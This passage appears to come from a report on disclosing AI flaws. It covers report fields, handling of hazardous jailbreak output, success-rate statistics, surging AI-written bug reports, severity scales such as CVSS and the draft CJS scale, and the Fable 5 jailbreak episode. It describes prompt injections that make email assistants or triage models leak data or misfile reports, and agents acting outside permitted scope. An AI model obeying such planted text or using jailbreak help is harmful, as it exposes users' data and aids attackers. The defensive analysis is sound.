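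A company running an AI programme may mark a report "informative" when retraining can only reduce the fault. A researcher who sees that status on a report of a serious jailbreak will assume that nobody cared, so the company should say plainly what it tried and what risk remains.

### What an AI flaw report should contain

A report of an ordinary flaw needs little more than the basics in the NCSC's model policy. GitHub also asks for evidence and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. It says pages of background or AI-written filler slow triage by making the finding harder to spot.

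Developers told Longpre and colleagues that when someone reports a fault in a model's behaviour, they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher reached it and where the researcher was, since local law may matter. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. But the name "Claude" covers several families and versions, with and without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface (API) and inside other companies' products, and each of these could behave differently.

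The team's form, also called FLARE-AI, has optional fields for much of the missing information, including session identifiers, statistics and the policy that the output breaks. The list below also includes settings and connected tools, which matter for agents.

| Item | What to write | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, with the date and time | The company may change a model without changing its name |
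| Access and settings | Website, app or API; reasoning mode; custom instructions | Each product may add its own instructions and filters |
| Full conversation | Every message in order, and the session identifier | Earlier messages affect later answers |
| Connected tools | Email, files, browser or memory, and what the agent may do with them | They determine how much damage an agent can do |
| Attempts and successes | "14 successes in 40 new conversations" | "Works reliably" could mean anything |
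| Harm | Who could get hurt, how, and which rule the output breaks | Staff may not see why a technical answer is dangerous |
| Publication | Whether the flaw is already public, or soon will be | It changes how fast staff must act |

Recipients told the FLARE-AI team that the last item was critical for setting priorities, yet only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked about it.

The first item is easy to get wrong. A sample report in the paper, about stealing part of a model's weights, lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system but describes complete weight matrices taken from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Anyone triaging it would have to ask the reporter which model was at risk.

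The harm entry should compare the chatbot's answer with its answer to a plain request. If the chatbot gives the same chemistry information to anyone who asks, the researcher hasn't bypassed a safeguard, but she may have found that one is missing. If she is competent to judge, she should also say whether the answer is correct and easy to find elsewhere.

A form with all these fields might put people off. Among the 12 systems, forms ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Researchers wanted short forms, while recipients wanted long ones. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, but it requires only six and shows only those relevant to the case. This seems the right compromise, because staff can ask for a missing setting later, provided the person finishes the form.

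*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source software projects, most of which had nothing to do with security. If a report didn't name the faulty component, the odds that maintainers would confirm it were about a third lower. Leaving out details of the reporter's computer and software made no measurable difference. The second result probably doesn't apply to hosted models, because a researcher can't reinstall last month's chatbot the way an engineer can reinstall an old version of a program. The chatbot's version and date may be the only clue to why an attack has stopped working.

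### Receiving dangerous material

A jailbreak report may contain the text that the safeguard should have blocked. If a researcher pastes instructions for making a pathogen into a web form, an ordinary ticketing system could email them to everyone on the security team. Submitting the report by email is worse, since copies stay in both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes. Under its retired disclosure programme, Anthropic asked people to email jailbreaks "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue" but didn't tell them what to leave out.

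A safer form would ask for the session identifier and a description with the dangerous passages removed. A few authorised employees could then open the conversation in the company's logs, so the researcher wouldn't have to send the dangerous text. This won't work if the model runs on the researcher's computer or inside another company's product. In that case, a specialist should arrange an encrypted transfer before the researcher sends anything. The company should store any copy where only named people can open it and set a date for deleting it.

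Companies that use AI to sort reports also risk prompt injection, because reports are untrusted text. A sentence hidden in an attachment might cause the model to mark the report as urgent or close a rival's report. The model should only suggest a category, and a person should make the decision. Staff should not send hazardous text to an outside supplier's model just to save reading time.

Sexual images of children, whether real or synthetic, need a separate rule because in some places it is illegal even to possess them or submit them as evidence. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database included guidance on this in its reporting process. FLARE-AI starts with a question about such material and, if the answer is yes, blocks the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Any company with an image or video model should do the same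 and have a lawyer write the instructions.

### When an attack works only some of the time

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires certain attacks on agents to work at least half the time, but the announcement doesn't say how many attempts it takes to show this.

Suppose a researcher plants text on a web page, and an agent that reads the page leaks a test file in 8 out of 20 attempts. The observed rate of 40% is below the threshold, but with only 20 attempts, an attack that really works half the time could easily score that low by chance. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical method, accounts for this by giving the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

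To test whether the true rate could be 50%, staff calculate the expected result, which is 10 successes in 20 attempts. The typical variation, or standard deviation, is the square root of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 2.2. Eight successes is less than one standard deviation below 10, so 50% remains possible. A 95% interval includes every rate whose expected result is within 1.96 standard deviations of the actual result. For 8 successes in 20 attempts, the interval runs from about 22% to 61%, which is too wide to be conclusive.

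With 40 successes in 100 attempts, the observed rate is still 40%, but a true rate of 50% would now produce 50 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Forty is two standard deviations below that, slightly over the limit. The interval runs from 31% to just under 50%, so the attack probably falls below the threshold, though only narrowly.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Does it meet a 50% threshold? |
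|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% | Unclear |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% | Unclear |
| 40 of 100 | 30.9% to 49.8% | Probably not |
| 60 of 100 | 50.2% to 69.1% | Probably |
| 180 of 400 | 40.2% to 49.9% | Probably not |

As the last row shows, staff need about four times as many attempts when the observed rate is only 5 points from the threshold as when it is 10 points away. A script can run 400 attempts on a chatbot overnight, but an agent that needs ten minutes for each task would take almost 17 hours to complete 100 attempts one after another.

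Staff can start with 20 attempts. Fifteen or more successes mean the attack's success rate is clearly above 50%, and five or fewer mean it is clearly below. Anything in between needs a longer run, whose length staff should choose in advance, because stopping as soon as the count looks right will bias the result. Each attempt should start a new conversation with the same settings, since a model that has just refused may be more likely to refuse again.

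The researcher's own count also needs some caution. If she tried 50 wordings and reported the one that did best, part of its success was probably luck, and it will tend to do worse when staff repeat it, even if she reported her results honestly. The form can ask how many other versions she tried.

An attack that misses the threshold may still be dangerous. If staff confirm from the logs that an agent leaked a file even once, they should pass the report to the engineers, whether or not it earns a reward.

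### The rise of AI-written reports

Bounty submissions have more than doubled since early 2026, according to HackerOne figures cited in *MobileCybench*. Staff used to treat a well-written report as a sign of careful work, but *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* points out that inexperienced or dishonest people can now generate reports that follow all the conventions and include error logs.

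The cURL project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026. Over the long term, about 15% of the reports it received were valid, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), but that share fell to 5% in 2025 while the number of reports reached a record. The project had tried changing its submission form, detecting AI-written text and relying on reporters' reputations, but none of these worked well.

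Then the reports improved. Liu and colleagues write that by April 2026 about 16% of cURL's reports were confirmed vulnerabilities. By October, cURL's maintainer was describing the problem as "high volume, high quality". Ending rewards may have driven away people who were sending junk for money, but that can't be the whole explanation, because AI-assisted reports were getting better elsewhere too.

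Liu and colleagues found signs of AI use in 0.7% of bug reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among AI-involved reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, the valid share rose by about five percentage points a quarter. Overall, AI-involved reports were more complete than others from the same project and period, but no more likely to be valid. The valid rate was about 11 points lower for reports in which AI had found the bug. Most of those reports were unresolved rather than wrong, as maintainers had given no clear verdict on 62%.

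Reports were also more likely to be valid if AI had helped to reproduce the bug or diagnose its cause, but help with the writing made no difference. Maintainers rejected about 24% of the reproduction steps or scripts that were explicitly AI-generated, compared with 5% of others, so a researcher who asks a model for a proof still has to run it. The team submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs, following its own advice on checking and reproducing findings. By the time of writing, maintainers had confirmed 37 and rejected two.

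The study could count AI use only when the reporter admitted it or the discussion made it clear, so the comparison group must include some AI-written reports. Language models also did most of the labelling, although a second model repeated the work and people settled the disagreements. The improvement over time is probably real, but the exact gap between AI-assisted and other reports is less certain.

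Google's experience in October was much worse than cURL's. It stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026 because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google gave no numbers with the announcement. It had already complained in March about invented bugs and trivial findings (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). One possible reason for the contrast is that Google's programme paid up to $31,337 for a report, while cURL by then paid nothing.

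### How programmes limit reports

Companies have responded to the flood in quite different ways:

| Programme | Limit | What researchers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, from May and July 2026 | Working proof required; up to four initial reports from people without a sufficient record | Earn a place in the private programme |
| Apple, from June 2026 | A cap on new reports from each researcher, with a 30-day cooling-off period | Apply for a higher cap |
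| Google's open-source bounty, from October 2026 | No new reports of product vulnerabilities | Report supply-chain flaws, or use another Google programme |
| Anthropic's unpaid programme, until May 2026 | Working proof required; staff could close false or theoretical reports written by AI | Use AI, but check its findings first |

Poireault (2026) explains in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the suspension does not affect earlier submissions, and that flaws closely tied to Google's AI products go to a separate bounty. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, but has not promised to reopen the program that year.

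Requiring a working proof is the best of these limits because it tests the finding regardless of who sent it. GitHub says it has "no problem" with AI tools as long as a person has validated the result. Anthropic's old wording was less careful. It listed reports "written by AI" beside automated scanner output, so a researcher who had used a model to tidy her English might have wondered whether the rule applied to her. Even a good rule on proof excludes some true reports that the company would want to receive. For example, a customer who briefly sees a stranger's chat in her own history may not know how to reproduce the problem.

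Limits based on a researcher's record are easier to run, because staff don't have to read anything before applying them. GitHub says its rule isn't "a wall against new researchers", and four attempts are enough for someone with one real finding, but a beginner may use them up while learning what counts. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites another approach, the deposits that the bounty platform Cantina attaches to submissions. A deposit discourages careless reports, but it also discourages people who are short of money, even if their findings are real.

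A cap on reports can delay serious ones, as Apple's reportedly did. Bynario, a Milan start-up with seven employees, says it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks. They included a chain that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* valued the chain at $200,000 in its headline. Apple's system accepted five of Bynario's reports in 2026 and then refused more, according to *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026) on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), which relays the *Financial Times*. Bynario says this delayed its report of the most serious finding. Apple replied that researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time and that it was now reviewing Bynario's findings.

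Bynario sells security software and stood to gain from the publicity, but a cap on the number of reports restricts a firm that has found 50 real flaws as much as a person who reports 50 nonexistent ones. The cap also makes the order of submission matter, so researchers with several findings have reason to report the most serious ones first.

Whether a filter is worthwhile depends heavily on the quality of the incoming reports. Suppose the imaginary AI company from the earlier cost example, which spends 45 minutes on each report at $75 an hour, gets 1,000 reports a year. It adopts a filter that stops 80% of the false reports and 20% of the true ones. The two columns use cURL's approximate shares of valid reports from 2025 and April 2026.

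| | 5% valid | 16% valid |
|---|---|---|
| True reports received | 50 | 160 |
| False reports stopped | 760 | 672 |
| True reports lost | 10 | 32 |
| Staff cost saved | $43,313 | $39,600 |
| Saving per true report lost | $4,331 | $1,238 |

At a 5% error rate, the company saves over $4,000 for each true report it loses, which might be acceptable if most of those reports are minor. At 16%, the same filter saves less than a third as much per lost report. A limit that made sense at the start of 2026 could therefore have stopped being worthwhile by the spring, even with the same wording. These error rates are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own, for example by reading a random 50 of the reports its filter stops each quarter and counting how many are true.

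The company can also allow a small exception to every limit. A researcher who has used up her quota, or has no record, could mark one report as an emergency and state in two sentences what an attacker could do today. Some people will abuse this option, but staff can read two sentences in far less than 45 minutes and can withdraw the option from anyone who abuses it.

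## Rating how serious a reported flaw is

Once staff have confirmed a flaw, they rate its severity. The rating determines how soon engineers start on the flaw, how much the researcher earns and who else hears about it. It can also set a deadline. According to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, the payment card industry's security standard has historically required organisations to fix flaws at or above a set score.

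A government may be among those told about flaws in the most capable models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify US officials of "significant" jailbreaks, so someone has to decide which ones qualify. The software industry has a common scale for rating ordinary flaws, but AI developers had no agreed scale for jailbreaks. In June 2026, a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

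### How CVSS rates a data leak

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* sorts facts about a flaw into four groups of metrics. Base metrics describe features of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. Threat metrics cover features that change over time, Environmental metrics cover one user's own systems, and Supplemental metrics add background. If nobody fills in the Threat and Environmental metrics, the calculation assumes the worst for both.

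CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* describes base metrics that cover how hard an attack is and what it damages. The difficulty metrics include the access an attacker needs and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. Damage means loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A score of 0.0 is rated None, 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

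CVSS works well for a prompt injection that makes an email assistant forward private messages to a stranger. The formula in version 3.1, which many organisations still use, is short enough to work by hand:

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

damage = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

score = 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

The four decimals in the top line mean that the attack works over a network and needs no special conditions, no account and no action by the victim. The 0.56 stands for a serious loss of confidentiality. The result is High, which seems right for a leak of private email.

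Two graders with the same facts could still give different scores. One might say the victim does nothing, while the other might say she has to ask the assistant to read her inbox. They might also disagree about whether the assistant and the mail system count as one system or two.

| | Victim does nothing | Victim asks the assistant to read her mail |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and mail count as one system | 7.5, High | 6.5, Medium |
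| Damage spreads to a separate mail system | 8.6, High | 7.4, High |

CVSS version 4.0 rates damage to the vulnerable system and to any other systems separately, instead of having graders choose whether a flaw affects one system or two. Neither version has a metric for how often an attack works. If an attack works one time in five, one grader could mark it as needing special conditions, which would cut the score from 7.5 to 5.9, but another could leave the score unchanged. A company should therefore write its own rule for AI products so that the rating doesn't depend on who grades the flaw.

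CVSS also leaves out much of what matters for agents. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also reports that CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with a decision framework called SSVC, partly because CVSS base scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

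For agents, one alternative is to rate what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action in a log from L0 to L6. At L0, the agent does only what the user wanted or refuses the planted instruction. At L6, it takes a chain of increasingly serious actions, such as sending private content to an outside address and then deleting the sent message. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks on agents, one defence had an attack success rate of zero, yet an agent using it still took an action outside its permitted scope. Grades from a panel of AI judges mostly matched the rule-based grades, but the judges were all weak at spotting escalating chains. A company that uses a model to suggest severity should therefore check the most serious cases by rule or by hand.

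### Why CVSS gives a dangerous jailbreak zero

Like the CVE programme's definition, CVSS counts only harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a jailbreak that gets instructions for a weapon scores zero for damage. The whole score is then 0.0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. CyberDefenders describes that band as "No measurable impact."

The severity of a jailbreak depends on how much it helps someone who wants to cause harm, which CVSS does not measure. A grader could score a jailbreak by treating the model's refusal rules as part of the system's integrity. However, a prompt that makes the chatbot swear would also damage integrity, and CVSS has only "low" and "high" to separate swearing from weapons instructions.

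Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks by severity because they can't eliminate them all. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, through which it gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive security work. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Graders score each one on four axes:

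| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score or zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Nothing that existing tools can't already do |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, for someone with little skill at prompting | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
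| Discoverability | The technique is already public, or almost anyone could find it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much someone needs to know about prompting language models. A technique could therefore be very hard to use and still give an expert hacker a new capability.

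The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed vulnerabilities and three are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick out the three, so the draft gives a lower score.

Graders add up the four scores to get a level. CJS-0 is informational, CJS-1 low, CJS-2 medium, CJS-3 high and CJS-4 critical, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), ratings range from CJS-0 for a harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials to CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many attack tasks.

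The axis scores are added together, with two exceptions. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, Anthropic may raise the level set by the total but not lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has no quick remedy, becomes much worse in combination with another open flaw, or produces an output dangerous enough to need a response by itself.

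The last of these reasons addresses a weakness in adding the scores. For example, a technique known only to its discoverer might find one unknown, critical flaw in software that half the world's banks use. The technique would score zero for breadth and discoverability, so its total would be low even though its output is extremely harmful. Anthropic can raise the level, but only if someone notices that the total is too low.

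A jailbreak scores lower on the discoverability axis if a trusted researcher keeps it to herself than if she posts it online. That makes sense as a measure of danger to the public, but a company that based rewards on this score would pay the least to researchers who kept jailbreaks secret. Companies that pay for jailbreaks should therefore leave this axis out when they calculate the payment.

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe class, it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is late to start responding. The public prompt that Mitchell describes would be rated CJS-4 before any attack took place, and Anthropic should make clear that such a prompt gets the same response.

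### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell at different times. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, software that many other programs use to record events. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Rapid7 lists its CVSS score as 10, the maximum.

In the December 2021 version, the grader starts by asking what else could have found the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could, so the jailbreak gives attackers something new and valuable. The grader then scores the other three axes, adds them up, and gets a level well above zero.

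In the present-day version, the model produces the same answer. But every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops at CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first try.

The flaw in a server that still runs the old version of Log4j is as serious as it was in 2021, and its CVSS base score is still 10. A jailbreak that helps someone find that flaw can have a different score on the CJS scale, which rates how much the jailbreak helps rather than how serious the flaw is.

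A CJS rating is therefore valid only for the date it was made. If a rival releases a model that does the same thing without a jailbreak, the level can fall to zero even though the developer has fixed nothing. If someone posts the technique online, discoverability rises.

A harder problem with the zero rule is deciding what counts as an existing tool. The draft mentions scanners, public attack software and "comparable publicly deployed resources", and Anthropic elsewhere includes weaker AI models. The draft doesn't say whether a rival's model counts if it also has to be jailbroken. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, describes tests of four leading models under the same conditions. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If a cheaply jailbroken rival counts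 as an existing tool, one company's poor safeguards make jailbreaks of other companies' models look harmless. The draft should count only what an attacker can get without breaking another developer's safeguards, or at least say which rule it uses.

### Other scales and where they disagree

A few days before Anthropic published its four axes, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a different four for the US government to use. Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls them universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is how many requests and subjects the jailbreak works on. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, with a low rating for anything already available elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

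Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for one question, a whole conversation or an agent's long task. The CJS draft has no direct equivalent. AISI's testing of Fable 5 shows why depth is worth recording. According to CNAS, AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Yet Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, because a jailbreak can work through a long task and still cover few kinds of request.

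CNAS's axes also cover every subject, including biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's private bounty for biology uses a threshold instead of a scale, and rewards only universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak that gets one complete and correct recipe for a pathogen would not qualify, although CNAS would presumably rate it very high for what it unlocks.

CNAS does not assign numbers to the four axes or explain how to combine them. This avoids a misleading total, but two officials could agree on all four ratings and still disagree about whether to act.

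0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, does use a formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the score as:

10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects affected + 0.3 × danger of the output)

Anyone can check a result, which is an advantage, but the weights produce some odd rankings. A technique that works on every vendor, model and subject scores 7.0 even if its output is completely harmless. A technique that gets the most dangerous output possible on every subject, but from only one of 31 models and one of five vendors, scores lower, at about 6.5.

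The 0DIN formula and the CJS draft can also shift a flaw's rating in opposite directions. If a technique works on rival models too, its 0DIN score rises because more vendors are affected, but its CJS level may fall because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The 0DIN score would be more useful to a company deciding which vendors to warn, and the CJS level to a developer deciding whether its own model has made the world more dangerous.

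Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems first distinguishes manipulating a model's answers, for example by prompt injection, from tampering with the model itself and from extracting private information through its answers. It then rates a flaw by its effect on security. This works very well for the leaking email assistant. Like CVSS, though, it is little help in rating a jailbreak whose only result is dangerous advice to the person who asked for it.

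The table applies CVSS, the CJS draft and CNAS's axes to four invented findings.

| Finding | CVSS | CJS draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes an assistant leak private email | Medium or High | Not covered | Not covered |
| One prompt gets detailed answers on many biological weapons | None | Not covered | High for unlocks and fairly high for universality |
| A public prompt helps find only flaws that scanners already find | None | CJS-0 | Low for unlocks, high for diffusion |
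| A secret, narrow technique finds an unknown flaw in widely used software | None for the technique; the flaw gets its own score | Low total, which Anthropic could raise | High for unlocks, low for universality and diffusion |

A developer of a chatbot with access to email and files needs at least two of these methods. The developer can use CVSS when a flaw puts someone else's data or system at risk, and a scale based on capability gain when the danger comes from what the model tells its own user.

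### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Less than three months earlier, it had judged existing safeguards insufficient for a model of this class and had let only a handful of organisations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026).

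Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS calls the government's action the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

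CNAS and Anthropic give different accounts of how this happened. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic's timeline includes neither point.

They differ more over how serious the jailbreak was. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", which makes the report more believable but doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do. Anthropic at first described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". On 26 June, two weeks after the order, CNAS still considered the severity contested.

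Citing a comparison with other models, Anthropic later concluded that the jailbreak had opened up only routine defensive work. It reported that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view the jailbreak unblocked only requests within that margin.

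This is good evidence that what the Amazon researchers obtained was not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is, because someone who got past the safeguards might then ask for something harder. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capabilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but it describes only the tests on the vulnerabilities in the report. For a full rating, graders would also need to try the technique on tasks that weaker models can't do.

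Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right about the severity, rerouting these requests does no harm, but the fix also removed very little help that attackers couldn't get anyway. It may mainly have satisfied the government.

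The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is about the safeguards as a whole. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not say this.

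On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably be rated CJS-0 on the scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards. CNAS's axes might well have produced a low rating too, since they also give less weight to capabilities that are already available. But neither scale would have settled the dispute on 12 June unless someone had already run the comparison with other models. A scale for emergencies needs a rule for what to assume until the evidence is in. CVSS defaults to the worst case for threats and surroundings until someone supplies the facts. A similar rule for jailbreaks would have justified temporary restrictions in June, and a fixed deadline for the tests would have kept those restrictions short.

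### Developers grading their own products

Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scale, which would probably clear it in the case that prompted the work. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon, whose researchers made the original report, is helping to draft it. But developers have reasons to rate their own flaws low. A low rating means less urgent work and often a smaller reward for the reporter. Since June 2026, it may also mean the developer can keep its product on sale. Anthropic pays nothing for reports of Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks, so it saves no money by rating them low, but any developer that rates its own jailbreak as critical must now consider how the government will respond.

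Barton-Cooper and Gleave report from experience that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so less well-connected researchers are unlikely to be treated better. This is one side's account of the disputes, and it gives no figures for how often developers were wrong.

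Developers have information that outsiders lack. They can see from their logs whether anyone else has used a technique, and whether monitoring would have caught an attacker who did. Software companies often rate their own flaws with CVSS for similar reasons. But an outsider can usually work out a CVSS score from the published facts, whereas a CJS score depends on tests of dangerous capabilities that few outsiders can run.

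A public rubric lets a researcher work out her own rating and see where it differs from the company's. This is less useful with the CJS draft because the developer chooses which tools to compare with, and a zero on the comparison axis ends the scoring. The rule against lowering the total gives no protection in that case. Developers should publish the list of tools they compared, or share it with the researcher if publishing it would be dangerous.

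The draft has no appeals process, and Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether to raise a level. A simple process could work. The researcher would name the axis she disputes and explain why, and someone outside the product team would reassess it within a week. The company should keep any temporary protection in place during the review, since attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

Outside graders would be more independent. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on several companies' models and rate them, as part of a wider government process. Government testers could compare models without favouring one developer. But they could overreact, and in June a government decision took the model away from everyone using it for ordinary work.

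Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent security organisation to run the scale, such as the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI or, ideally, OWASP. OWASP already has a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System (version 0.8) that covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

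FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that outsiders can grade safeguards without a developer's permission. It measures how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably, which reflects the strength of the safeguards more than the seriousness of any one jailbreak. Outside grades are also open to dispute. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety.

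Developers have since moved towards a shared scale. On 10 November 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in the July draft. It remains unclear whether the proposal revises the CJS scale or is separate from it, and whether any developer has committed to using it. An industry-wide scale would make it harder for one company to bend the rules in its own favour, but companies would still be rating flaws in their own systems.

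Until an outside body takes over the job, a company can at least show researchers how it reached a rating. For an invented cyber jailbreak, its note might read:

> We rated your technique on 14 October. It found six flaws. Two public models and a scanner found five of them without a jailbreak. None found the sixth, so capability gain is above zero. The technique worked on one type of flaw, needed about 30 attempts each time and is not public, so the other scores are low. We have raised the total from low to high because the sixth flaw is in software that many hospitals use. We will rate the technique again if it becomes public or another model finds the sixth flaw. If you disagree with a score, you can tell us which one, and a reviewer outside the product team will repeat the test within a week.

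A researcher who gets this note can see that the rating depends on the sixth flaw. If she knows of a public tool that finds it, or of a seventh flaw that the company missed, she knows what to send.

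## Fixing the flaw, publishing it and telling other companies

A repair to a model may only make an attack less likely to work, so a company has to decide when the flaw is fixed well enough to publish. The same flaw may also remain unfixed in another company's product.

### Repairs and what they leave behind

The times below are rough, and a company may use several of these repairs at once.

| Repair | Usual time | What it leaves behind |
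|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Hours to weeks | Similar mistakes elsewhere in the code |
| Narrower permissions for an agent | Hours to days | A model that still obeys planted text but can do less about it |
| New filter or classifier | Days to weeks | Attacks it doesn't recognise, and harmless requests it blocks |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | A lower chance of the fault, and old copies of the model |
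| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Customers without a product |

A code patch is the most dependable fix because code does the same thing every time. It can help even when the weakness is in a model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes a 2019 flaw at the email security company Proofpoint. Someone who collected enough of its filter's scores could build a copycat model and exploit it. The remedy was to limit the information the system gave out, which doesn't require a new model.

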